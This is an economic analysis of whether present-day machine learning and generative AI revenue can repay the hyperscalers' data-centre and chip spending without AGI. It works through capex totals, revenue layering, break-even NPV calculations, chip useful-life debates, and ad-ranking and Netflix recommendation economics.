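# Does the commercial value of ordinary machine learning justify current AI investment without artificial general intelligence?

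## What is being valued, and what would count as justified?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks have used it for decades to catch stolen cards, and shops to forecast how much stock to order. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, technology companies began to spend far more. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on assets that a company uses for more than a year, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them. The big cloud companies' capex will come to about $848 billion in 2026, according to a count by the research group Exponential View summarised in Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*.

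According to Axios' *What AI's spending boom is really buying* (2025), the companies say they need the new data centres both to train models on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to run services for today's customers. If the services alone can repay the money, AGI would be a bonus; otherwise, the spending is a bet on a technology that does not exist yet, which is roughly the position the investor David Cahn takes in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*.

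### Three sources of value

Predictive machine learning scores, ranks, classifies or forecasts within one task, such as choosing which advertisement to show, flagging payments that look fraudulent, or estimating how many umbrellas a shop will sell in March. Its output is a number or a choice from a list. It mostly earns money as part of another product. For example, a better prediction of who will click makes an ad slot worth more.

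Generative AI produces text, code, images or actions. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), a framework for assessing software businesses, distinguishes predictive systems, which estimate probabilities from existing data, from generative AI, which creates and transforms content. Companies sell generative AI directly, by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text that models read and write). The products are assistants, which answer requests, and agents, which also act, for example by running code they have written.

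AGI here means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody sells it, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that it has no well-defined business model, unlike AI that companies sell for particular uses. The paper also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI arrives when it generates at least $100 billion in profits. That definition is no use for this report's question, because a company could meet it by selling enough coding assistants. Hardly any large commercial success could then count as success without AGI.

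"Standard machine learning" can therefore mean predictive machine learning alone (the narrow reading) or everything on sale today, including chatbots and coding agents (the wide reading). The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, follows the wide reading. It classes ChatGPT and agents as "specialized" AI because they cannot do every task a person can. It leaves AGI almost entirely out of its economics, on the grounds that a machine that could do all human tasks would bring explosive growth and a very different world.

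The choice of reading changes the answer considerably, because the narrow reading excludes generative AI, which took nearly half of all private AI funding in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). This report answers the question under both readings below.

### Why the line blurs

The different sources of value share one technology. Engineers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text, using the same basic procedure as for an ad-ranking system. The procedure compares each prediction with the actual result, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Later rounds of training turn the predictor into an assistant. The labs have found that more data, more computing power and larger models improve performance fairly predictably, and they are using that approach to pursue AGI. If AGI comes, these same methods may well have produced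 it, so "standard" cannot refer to the method.

Predictive and generative products are merging too. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) describes a change in how the company picks advertisements. Its older system, which was purely predictive machine learning, scored each candidate ad separately. The new one uses large language models to evaluate the ads and the person's preferences together and predict the best match. Meta also runs every public post in Instagram's main feeds through a language model, and its ranking systems use the results. Advertisers are still paying for predictions about who will buy, but a generative model now does part of the predicting.

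The same chip can also serve different purposes. Meta told investors that a substantial amount of its computing power trains new models, while the rest serves ads, consumer products and business agents. It added that outsiders had offered to rent its capacity for well over what Meta had paid for it. A company might buy chips hoping to build superintelligence and earn the money back from advertising, so its motive for investing is a poor guide to whether the investment will be profitable.

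A more useful test is whether the revenue depends on abilities already on sale or on abilities still to come. Revenue from subscriptions to a coding agent that works today passes, but revenue forecast on the assumption that the same agent will run whole departments in 2029 does not. The test is strict, because it also excludes revenue that depends on a moderately better model next year, which few people would call AGI. One can apply it by supposing that AI capabilities stay at today's level while more people and firms adopt them (the stopped-progress case). You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while in this case as existing models spread.

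Some revenue is still hard to classify with this test. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, the economist Brad DeLong asks whether customers pay because the tools are useful now or because they want to be ready for later versions that will be, and answers that nobody knows. The sellers also rely on both present and future capabilities. Anthropic earns its revenue from models that customers already use, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus as basing its core business plan on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI. On that reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

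### Following the money from customer to chip maker

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) divides the generative AI business into three layers: applications, which are closest to the customer; AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the leading models; and infrastructure. The infrastructure belongs largely to the hyperscalers, the owners of the biggest data-centre fleets (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and, by some counts, SpaceX). Chip makers, above all Nvidia, supply the hyperscalers. Some firms occupy several layers. Alphabet, for example, trains its own models, runs them in its own data centres and sells the result.

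In an example from Exponential View, as retold by Business Engineer, a customer pays $100 for Cursor, a program that helps write software. Cursor pays roughly $60 of that to a lab for the use of its model, and the lab pays roughly $30 to a cloud company for computing. Suppose also that half of that $30 goes towards the cost of the chips (an assumption for the arithmetic, not a measured share).

| Company | Takes in | Passes on | Keeps |
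|---|---|---|---|
| Application | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| AI lab | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud company | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Chip maker | $15 | – | $15 |
| Total | $205 | $105 | $100 |

Each company can truthfully report what it took in as AI revenue. Add the four figures and the industry appears to have earned $205, when one customer spent $100. The last column avoids the error by counting only what each company keeps before its other costs. (The chip maker has suppliers of its own, which the table ignores.)

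DeLong, again using Exponential View's estimates, estimates that customers paid $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. After payments down the chain, application companies kept $2.5 billion of it, the labs $5 billion and the data-centre operators $22.5 billion. Over the same three months, buyers paid Nvidia $81.6 billion for chips. Cahn has repeated the quip that if a dollar comes in at the top, Nvidia keeps $1.20. This is possible because customers pay for this month's use, while a cloud company pays for a chip up front and hopes to earn the money back over several years. Until then, it has to cover the difference with profits from other businesses, loans or new shares.

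The layers are closely linked. Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers account for around half of the revenue from Nvidia's flagship AI chips. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites reported accounts for OpenAI that show about 81% of its 2025 cost of revenue going to Microsoft. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Sacra puts its revenue at 1.72 times that, so about 58 cents of each dollar went on computing. That share includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests, so the remaining 42 cents is not a profit margin on sales. The contracts between layers also differ in length. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic has committed to huge purchases of computing while its customers can leave at any time.

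Anthropic books the full price of sales made through cloud providers, while OpenAI books only its share, so their revenue figures are not directly comparable. When Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud, for example, the customer pays Amazon, but Anthropic is the seller of record, as SemiAnalysis explains. Both labs' headline figures are usually run rates, meaning the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days' revenue by 13 (Evans, 2026). In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion then in circulation. Investors had scaled the figure up to match Anthropic's method, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and shares in Oracle and several chip companies fell by 3 to 6% on the day of the report.

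*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) found that estimates for the whole market vary even more, because some analysts count only what businesses deliberately spend on AI and others include the full price of any device with an AI feature. A revenue total means little unless you know which layer it comes from and what the analyst subtracted.

### Three meanings of "justified"

For an investor, spending is justified if it earns at least the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. The standard way to check is net present value (NPV), which converts future receipts to their value today and subtracts the amount spent.

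Suppose a company pays $100 million for chips with a useful life of two years, useful life being the number of years over which the owner expects an asset to earn revenue. Each year the chips bring in $80 million and cost $20 million to run, which leaves $60 million. The cost of capital is 10%. A dollar due in a year is then worth 1/1.10 dollars now, about 91 cents, because 91 cents invested at 10% would grow into it. A dollar due in two years is worth 1/1.10², about 83 cents. In millions:

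NPV = −100 + 60/1.10 + 60/1.10² = −100 + 54.5 + 49.6 = +4.1

The investment pays. Now let a price war cut the second year's revenue by $10 million:

NPV = −100 + 60/1.10 + 50/1.10² = −100 + 54.5 + 41.3 = −4.1

The company still collects $110 million on a $100 million outlay, but its investors would have done better elsewhere. Break-even revenue, the amount that just repays the investment and its cost of capital, is about $77.6 million a year in this example. A third working year at the original $60 million would add $45 million to the NPV, far more than the price war took away, which is why people argue so hard about how long chips last. For a real fleet, KPMG (2025) calculates receipts from the margin on each token, the number of tokens served and the share of capacity in use.

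Only incremental revenue should count, meaning revenue that would not exist without the investment. Meta sold $59.4 billion of advertising in the second quarter of 2026, but it already had a large advertising business before it bought the latest chips. Even the growth isn't all due to the chips, since Meta credited part of the rise in its ad prices to a better economy and to exchange rates.

The example also shows why capacity already built should be judged separately from capacity still planned. Once the company has bought the chips, it has already spent the $100 million, so it should keep running them as long as they bring in more than the $20 million a year they cost to run. A planned data centre has to bring in at least the full $77.6 million a year.

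For society, spending is justified if the gains to everyone exceed the resources used up. Many of those gains never reach the investor. Someone who would have paid $50 a month for an assistant but pays $20 receives $30 a month of consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Gains in production should appear in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, or in total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Private returns can be higher or lower than social returns. An ad system that only moves a sale from one shop to another earns its owner money but gives society little, while a cheap and excellent assistant can benefit society a lot and earn its owner little. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) makes the related point that evidence of real economic value does not show that market valuations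 are correct.

A decision can also be justified if it was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Suppose the company in the example had seen an even chance of clearing $90 million or $35 million a year. The good outcome has an NPV of about +$56 million and the bad one about −$39 million, for an average of about +$8 million. Buying the chips would be reasonable on those odds, and a later loss would not show otherwise.

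Rivalry complicates this. KPMG describes hyperscalers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm's sensible choice leaves them all worse off. Each firm likely fears that spending too little would give a rival a permanent lead in AGI, so each spends more than it would if the others held back. A firm can limit its exposure by deciding in stages. Meta says that for 2028 and beyond, it is putting buildings and networks in place now and waiting to choose servers until it can see how fast people are adopting AI.

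## How much is being spent, and how much must it earn?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta make most of the investment. Their combined capital spending was roughly flat in 2022 and 2023, then grew by about two-thirds a year in 2024 and 2025. Their latest guidance implies a further rise of about three-quarters in 2026.

| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
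| Amazon | about 64 | about 53 | 83.0 | 134.7 | about 220 |
| Microsoft | about 29 | about 41 | about 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | about 32 | 52.5 | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Meta | over 28 | about 28 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Total | 159 | 154 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the 2026 guidance from the companies' October earnings calls. The 2025 column comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, on Fitzgerald's blog, and the earlier figures marked "about" are calculated from its growth rates. Amazon's 2024 spending is from Platformonomics (2025), and Alphabet's and Meta's are from *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. For 2022, Alphabet's figure is from Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, Amazon's is calculated from the increase Voronoi reports, and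 the total is from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

Other totals for 2026 range from Vanguard's $777 billion to Exponential View's $848 billion, partly because analysts include different companies. Oracle, for example, raised its capex from $6.7 billion in 2022 to $35.5 billion in 2025, which was 58% of its revenue. Analysts also define capex differently. Microsoft's 2025 capex was $118 billion including finance leases (long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases on credit) and $83 billion in the Compare the Cloud data. Epoch AI built a consistent series from company filings, counting cash spending and new finance leases for five companies, and found growth of 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025.

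For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's chart is that the hyperscalers will spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Such forecasts have been too low in the past. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected capex to grow by roughly 20% that year, but it grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs.

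### How much of the spending is for AI?

The companies don't disclose exactly how much of their capex goes to AI data centres. Amazon comes closest, since it reports the capex of its cloud business, AWS, separately from that of its shops and warehouses. AWS accounted for 64% of Amazon's capex in 2024, 72% in 2025, and about 65% in the third quarter of 2026 ($51.1 billion out of $78.7 billion). But AWS also rents out ordinary computing, so these figures are upper limits on the share Amazon spends on AI data centres. Alphabet says only that the "vast majority" of its spending goes on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments.

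The four companies in the table spent about $154 billion in 2023, before most of the boom. If their spending on everything except AI has stayed at that level, then about $575 billion of the $730 billion they plan for 2026, or nearly four-fifths, is additional spending on AI. This rough estimate may be too high, because ordinary cloud computing has grown since 2023, or too low, because some of the 2023 spending was already for AI, including the systems that rank advertisements.

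Besides the hyperscalers, companies that build data centres for rent and companies that make equipment are also investing in AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment across this wider industry will total around $1 trillion worldwide in 2026 and just under $600 billion in the United States.

### Who pays for it?

Until recently the companies could pay for all of this out of their own income. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex, fell 70%, from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

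Amazon has gone furthest in spending more cash than it generates. Its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, which Amazon attributed mainly to investment in AI. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) puts the figure at minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. Epoch AI had extended the trends in company filings, with operating cash flow growing by 23% a year and cash capex by 70%, and projected that capex would overtake operating cash flow for five companies combined around the third quarter of 2026. It expected this to happen at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the second half of that year, but it happened earlier at both. Alphabet's quarter included a European fine and a large bill for inventory, though, so that quarter alone doesn't establish a trend.

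*AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, puts the turning point much earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, when the largest technology firms' capital investment first exceeded what they earned from operations. That is hard to reconcile with $209 billion of free cash flow over the same twelve months, unless "earned" means operating profit, which is usually smaller than operating cash flow.

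A company can report a profit while spending more cash than it brings in, because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a company pays $60 million for servers that last six years, the cash is gone at once, but its accounts record a cost of $10 million a year. This is how Alphabet could report a profit of $26.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Its capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $28.7 billion of notes (a form of debt) and $12.4 billion of stock in the quarter, according to Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

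The companies use such different financing arrangements that no single figure covers how much of the investment rests on debt and leases. Finance leases made up some $29 billion of Microsoft's 2025 capex, or about a quarter. Meta holds 20% of two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion, and other investors are to put up the rest. Meta is committed to paying rent once the buildings open in 2028 and 2029, but most of the $41 billion may never appear in its capex.

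For the industry as a whole, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the hyperscalers' extra computing will cost roughly $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with more than half coming from outside capital. About 40% of the total would be debt, mostly private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), at some $800 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that the 40% understates the borrowing on the data centre buildings. Hyperscalers tend to pay for the chips themselves, while outside lenders finance the buildings, where debt is often 70 to 80% of the cost.

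Private credit funds already had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies at the start of 2026, and Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, think that could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. They also found that these funds charge AI companies about the same interest margin as other borrowers. Lenders therefore seem to regard AI as an average risk, while share prices imply exceptional profits. The bulletin concludes that either the lenders are underestimating the risk or the shareholders are overestimating the earnings. (Both could be right if AI companies turn out to be safe and very profitable, but few investments are.)

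### The projection to 2032

Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, has also estimated what the whole American build-out would cost. A draft from March 2026 starts with a single campus that draws 200 megawatts of power, about as much as 150,000 to 200,000 homes:

- The building costs about $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion.
- Substations and grid connections add $0.4 billion.
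- Chips and other computing equipment cost about $40 million per megawatt. With 70% of the capacity given over to AI training, that comes to $5.6 billion.

A 200-megawatt data center campus costs $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Announced and planned projects could add as much as 200 gigawatts of capacity in the United States between 2026 and 2032. That is equivalent to a thousand such campuses, which would cost $8.2 trillion.

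By September the estimate had risen to $10.3 trillion through 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, according to a new draft for a Brookings conference cited in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026). That would be a larger share than America's railways, highways or electric grid took. The March draft counts every announced project, and developers may well cancel many of them. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that draft, the United States had only about 50 gigawatts of data centres, with 36 more under construction. The total is best taken as the cost of building everything now planned.

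Goldman Sachs reaches a similar order of magnitude by taking Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales and working out what buildings and power the chips would require. On that basis, annual AI capex rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, totaling about $7.6 trillion. The two methods measure what the industry plans to build and how many chips analysts expect it to buy. Neither is based on what customers will pay, so they don't show whether any of the spending would earn a return.

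### Deriving break-even revenue

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that will last five years, and its cost of capital is 10%. Finding the revenue it needs to break even takes three steps.

The first is to value a steady income. Discounted at 10%, as in the earlier two-year example, five yearly payments of one dollar are worth

0.909 + 0.826 + 0.751 + 0.683 + 0.621 = 3.79 dollars today.

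One dollar a year for *n* years at a cost of capital *r* is worth F = (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r.

The second step is to divide the $100 billion investment by that factor, 3.79. The result is $26.4 billion, the cash that the chips must bring in every year. Of this, $20 billion repays the original investment, and the remaining $6.4 billion pays the lenders and shareholders for waiting to get their money back.

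The third step calculates the revenue needed to produce that cash. If half of each dollar of revenue is left after paying for electricity, staff and repairs (a cash margin of 50%), the company needs $26.4 billion / 0.5, or about $53 billion, of revenue a year. If the chips last only three years, the factor falls to 2.49, the cash needed rises to $40.2 billion a year and the revenue needed rises to about $80 billion.

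Each year's spending needs its own revenue, and these requirements overlap. Chips bought in 2026 must still be earning in 2030, alongside those bought in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The $416 billion from 2025 plus Vanguard's consensus figures for 2026 to 2029 comes to about $4.6 trillion. At $53 billion of revenue a year for every $100 billion spent, that requires about $2.4 trillion in 2030 alone. This rough estimate is on the high side because it treats all capex as AI spending and assumes all of it lasts five years.

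*What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes the investment as given and infers the growth that firms must be expecting.

### What the published estimates require

The most detailed recent estimate comes from *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), by Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research who believe that AI is a financial bubble. They take as given the AI capex of six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) and calculate the revenue needed to repay it, discounting future revenue in the same way as above. Their low figure is the revenue needed to break even, and their high figure is what the companies would need to match the return from their existing businesses.

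| Spending | Amount | Revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment since 2024 | about $1.2 trillion | $2.4–3.8 trillion over the next six years |
| Forecast spending, 2026–2030 | $5.7 trillion | $13.1–18.7 trillion over the next ten years |

Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the six companies have so far made $277 billion in AI revenue against the $1.2 trillion. In the next year alone, the companies would need to make $520 billion to $850 billion, which is three to four and a half times their estimated AI revenue for this year. The requirement would be even higher without circular revenue, which arises when a company sells to a business it partly owns. For instance, Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which buys computing from Amazon.

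The simple formula gives answers inside both of their ranges. With a five-year asset life, an ordinary 10% cost of capital and a 50% margin, $1.2 trillion of investment requires about $3.2 trillion of revenue over the life of the assets, and $5.7 trillion requires about $15 trillion. Anyone who accepts assumptions close to these will reach a similar conclusion without needing an exotic model.

They write that the $2.4 trillion to $3.8 trillion amounts to current AI revenue growing 13 to 45 times in six years, but that multiple can't describe growth in annual revenue. Their figures for next year imply that the companies made around $180 billion this year, and 13 times that is $2.3 trillion, nearly the whole of the lower six-year total. Spread evenly over the six years, the revenue required on money already spent is about $400 billion to $630 billion a year, or roughly two to three and a half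 times this year's revenue. That is demanding because the companies need it soon, but it is much less extreme than 45 times. Peck's summary overstates the growth even more, with revenue tripling or quadrupling every year for a decade, when even tripling would multiply it about 59,000 times.

Bernstein and Cummings calculate that the companies would have to earn about as much from AI in the next ten years as they earned from everything in the past ten to break even on their planned spending.

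Other estimates of the required revenue are similar. Callum Williams of The Economist, who found in July 2026 that AI revenues were growing fast but not fast enough, compared several independent estimates that autumn. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that they all fall between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion of incremental AI revenue a year by 2030. The post describes this as five to six times current revenue, which implies current revenue of around $500 billion. That is more than twice the roughly $180 billion above, so the comparison must use a much broader definition of AI revenue, and the dollar range is more informative than the multiple.

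The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Different people made the estimates, but anyone who starts from the same capital spending forecasts and assumes a similar chip lifespan will get a similar answer. If those inputs are wrong, all of the estimates will be wrong.

Amazon told investors in October 2026 that AWS could reach $1 trillion in revenue in the next five to ten years. Even if AWS did so by 2030 and all the revenue came from AI, it would cover only about two-fifths of the low estimate of $2.4 trillion.

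Goldman Sachs is more optimistic. According to Peck, the bank concluded in a September 2026 analysis that the hyperscalers' AI revenues were still too low to break even on their capex, but that the companies would eventually get a return. Cummings partly agrees, having also told Axios that AI would probably produce trillions of dollars in profits, but too late to justify the investment. If the chips last five years, companies that invest three years too early can lose their money even if they are right about the technology.

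An earlier estimate by JPMorgan was far lower. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* reported the bank's view that $5 trillion of infrastructure up to 2030 would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue, which is only 13% of the investment. Even if all of that revenue were profit, the assets would have to earn it for about 15 years to repay the money at a 10% cost of capital. That may be reasonable for a building, but nobody in the dispute over chips thinks chips last that long.

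### How long does a chip keep earning?

The companies have been lengthening the useful lives they assume for their servers in their accounts. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon and Oracle moved from five to six in 2024, and Meta from five to five and a half in January 2025. *Depreciation* (2025), a blog post by an early Nvidia employee, cites The Economist for these changes and argues that they make profits look higher. Amazon has since gone back to five years for some of its equipment, a change it expected to reduce its 2025 operating profit by about $700 million. In October 2026 Alphabet was still using six years for its servers and networking equipment.

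The critics' strongest evidence that AI chips lose their value quickly comes from Nvidia's own chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said in 2025 that once the company's new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation. Nvidia now releases a new AI chip every year, and each generation does more work for the same electricity. The short-seller Jim Chanos has argued that if Meta's AI chips last only two or three years, most of its profits are materially overstated. The Economist calculated that, if the ratio of market value to profit stayed the same, writing servers off over three years would reduce the market value of five big technology companies by $780 billion, and writing them off over two years would reduce it by $1.6 trillion.

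Those sums, however, conflate a chip's accounting life, the period over which a company depreciates it, with its economic life, the period over which it earns more than it costs to run. The accounting life only determines the years in which the cost appears in the accounts. Shortening it doesn't change cash flow, so it gives a shareholder who looks at cash no reason to value the company less. Break-even depends on the chip's economic life.

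Rental prices give some evidence about that. In late 2024 a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, cost around $50,000. In early 2025 it rented for about $3.20 an hour, and by September the lowest price on the market was $2.80. By the break-even formula, at a 10% cost of capital and a 50% margin, a $50,000 chip that runs every hour of the year must rent for about $3.01 an hour if it lasts five years, and for $4.59 if it lasts three. So at $2.80 the owner loses a little money if the chip lasts five years and a great deal if it lasts three, before paying for the building that houses it.

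But $2.80 was the lowest price, set by small providers competing for customers. The same post quotes the Financial Times journalist Bryce Elder, who found that prices at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had hardly changed. More recent evidence is better for the owners. Goldman Sachs's indicators of AI spending, which include chip rental rates, were near the top of their range since 2022, according to a second-hand account by the website AskFuzz. Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, which fits the offers Meta has received for its capacity.

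This supports the companies' main reply that old chips stay in use as long as they earn more than their electricity and upkeep cost, even after better ones appear. *Depreciation* accepts this test but predicts that AI chips will fail it early, by analogy with Bitcoin-mining machines. One estimate put the mining machines' economic life at 16 months, while miners' accounts assumed five years. The analogy is shaky because all Bitcoin miners compete for a fixed number of new coins, so every faster machine takes income from the slower ones. Demand for AI can grow, and in a shortage both old and new chips are needed.

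Scarce electricity can be a reason to scrap old chips early. If a site can't get more power, an old chip has to earn more than its electricity bill to be worth keeping, because a new chip could earn more with the same power. But racks of the newest chips draw 80 to 120 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for older servers, and need liquid cooling, so many existing buildings can't take them. Older chips may stay in use longer in those buildings.

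On present evidence, an assumption of five or six years looks defensible for the chips already installed. It is riskier for future chips, because today's high rents come from a shortage that the companies plan to spend more than a trillion dollars a year to end.

### Which assumptions move the answer most?

As a starting point, $100 billion of spending requires about $53 billion of revenue a year, assuming a five-year asset life, a 10% cost of capital and a 50% cash margin. The formula can be used to calculate how much the required revenue changes with each assumption.

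| Change one assumption | Yearly revenue required |
|---|---|
| Cash margin of 30% | $88 billion |
| Chips last three years | $80 billion |
| Revenue starts a year late | $69 billion |
| Cost of capital of 15% | $60 billion |
| Cost of capital of 7% | $49 billion |
| Chips last six years | $46 billion |
| 35% of the money buys buildings that last 20 years | $43 billion |
| Cash margin of 70% | $38 billion |

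The margin matters most, though it gets much less attention than the life of the chips. It is also sensitive to price cuts. Suppose a data centre earns $100 and costs $50 to run. If competition forces it to cut prices by 20% and its costs stay the same, revenue falls to $80 and the cash left over falls by 40%, from $50 to $30.

Delay is expensive because chips age whether or not anyone uses them. The third row of the table describes chips that sit without power for a year and then earn revenue for only four. Getting a grid connection can take several years, and Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Slow adoption by customers also leaves chips with less time to earn revenue.

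A higher cost of capital would raise the required revenue modestly. Peck points out that Bernstein and Cummings assume the cost of capital won't rise much, although interest rates are going up. But even an increase from 10% to 15% adds only about 13% to the revenue a five-year asset must earn, though it would add far more for a longer-lived asset such as a railway.

About 35% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on data centres, which the company depreciates over 7 to 40 years. Any calculation that writes off everything in five years, including the one above that arrived at $2.4 trillion, therefore overstates the annual cost of buildings. Using longer lives for them would lower the requirement for 2030 to about $2 trillion, if the buildings can house later generations of chips.

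How much the companies go on to build matters more than any of these. The $1.2 trillion already spent must earn a few hundred billion dollars a year, and the plans up to 2030 must earn trillions. The companies could cancel planned spending if revenue disappoints, but they have already signed contracts for much of it. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and a further $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun, some of which run past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

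## What does machine learning earn in advertising and recommendations?

Meta earned $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). It uses machine learning to choose those ads and most of the posts around them. Unlike Amazon or Microsoft, Meta has no large cloud business, so it has to recover the cost of its data centres mainly through advertising. Its models affect revenue more directly than the predictive systems economists have studied in other kinds of firm.

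### From a prediction to a price

When someone opens Instagram, many advertisers compete for each ad slot. Each has told Meta what action it wants, such as a purchase, and how much it will pay for one. A ranking model estimates the chance that this person will take that action. Meta multiplies the bid by that chance, adjusts for the quality of the ad, and gives the slot to the ad with the highest score.

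Suppose a shoe shop will pay $20 for a sale and a bank will pay $50 for a new account. A crude model uses only the averages: 10 in every 10,000 viewers buy the shoes and 3 open an account. A thousand views are then worth $20 to the shop and $15 to the bank, so the shop outbids the bank for every ad slot. A better model can identify which half of the viewers are runners.

| Value of 1,000 views | Runners | Everyone else |
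|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | $36 (18 sales per 10,000 views) | $4 (2 sales) |
| Bank | $5 (1 account per 10,000 views) | $25 (5 accounts) |

If the runners see the shoe ad and everyone else sees the bank ad, the average value of a thousand views rises from $20 to $30.50 with the same number of ads.

How much of this the platform keeps depends on competition. In a common type of auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. With the crude model, the shop paid $15. With the better model and only these two bidders, the shop pays $5 for the runners and the bank pays $4 for the rest. The ads work better, but the platform earns less than a third as much. If dozens of shoe shops want the runners and dozens of banks want everyone else, however, they bid the prices up towards $36 and $25. Meta has millions of advertisers, so better predictions usually raise its prices.

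Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* describes two ways to increase ad sales, showing more ads and charging more for each. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta showed 14% more ads at a 12% higher average price, which together account for the 27% growth in its ad revenue (Meta, 2026). Better ranking of ads raises the price, and better ranking of posts keeps people on the app longer, so they see more ads. Meta credits its recommendations with most of a double-digit rise in time spent on Instagram. However, some of the extra ads came from putting ads in new places, such as its Threads app, rather than from better predictions.

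### Recommendations at Netflix

A subscription service earns more when customers take longer to cancel, but nothing extra when they watch one more film. If 2% of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for 50 months. Cutting that rate to 1.9% extends the average stay to nearly 53 months, which raises revenue per subscriber by about 5%.

The contribution of recommendations is hard to measure because Netflix recommends titles that people might have found anyway. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) studied about two million American subscribers over five weeks in early 2025. (Netflix employed or paid all the researchers.) Their statistical model uses each person's viewing history to estimate how much that person would like each of about 7,000 titles, and adds a bonus for titles on the homepage. To separate the bonus from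 the person's taste, they used the random variation that Netflix builds into its recommendations so that the system can keep learning.

They then checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some categories of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual choices. Finally, they simulated replacing the current system with simpler ones.

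| Replacement system | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

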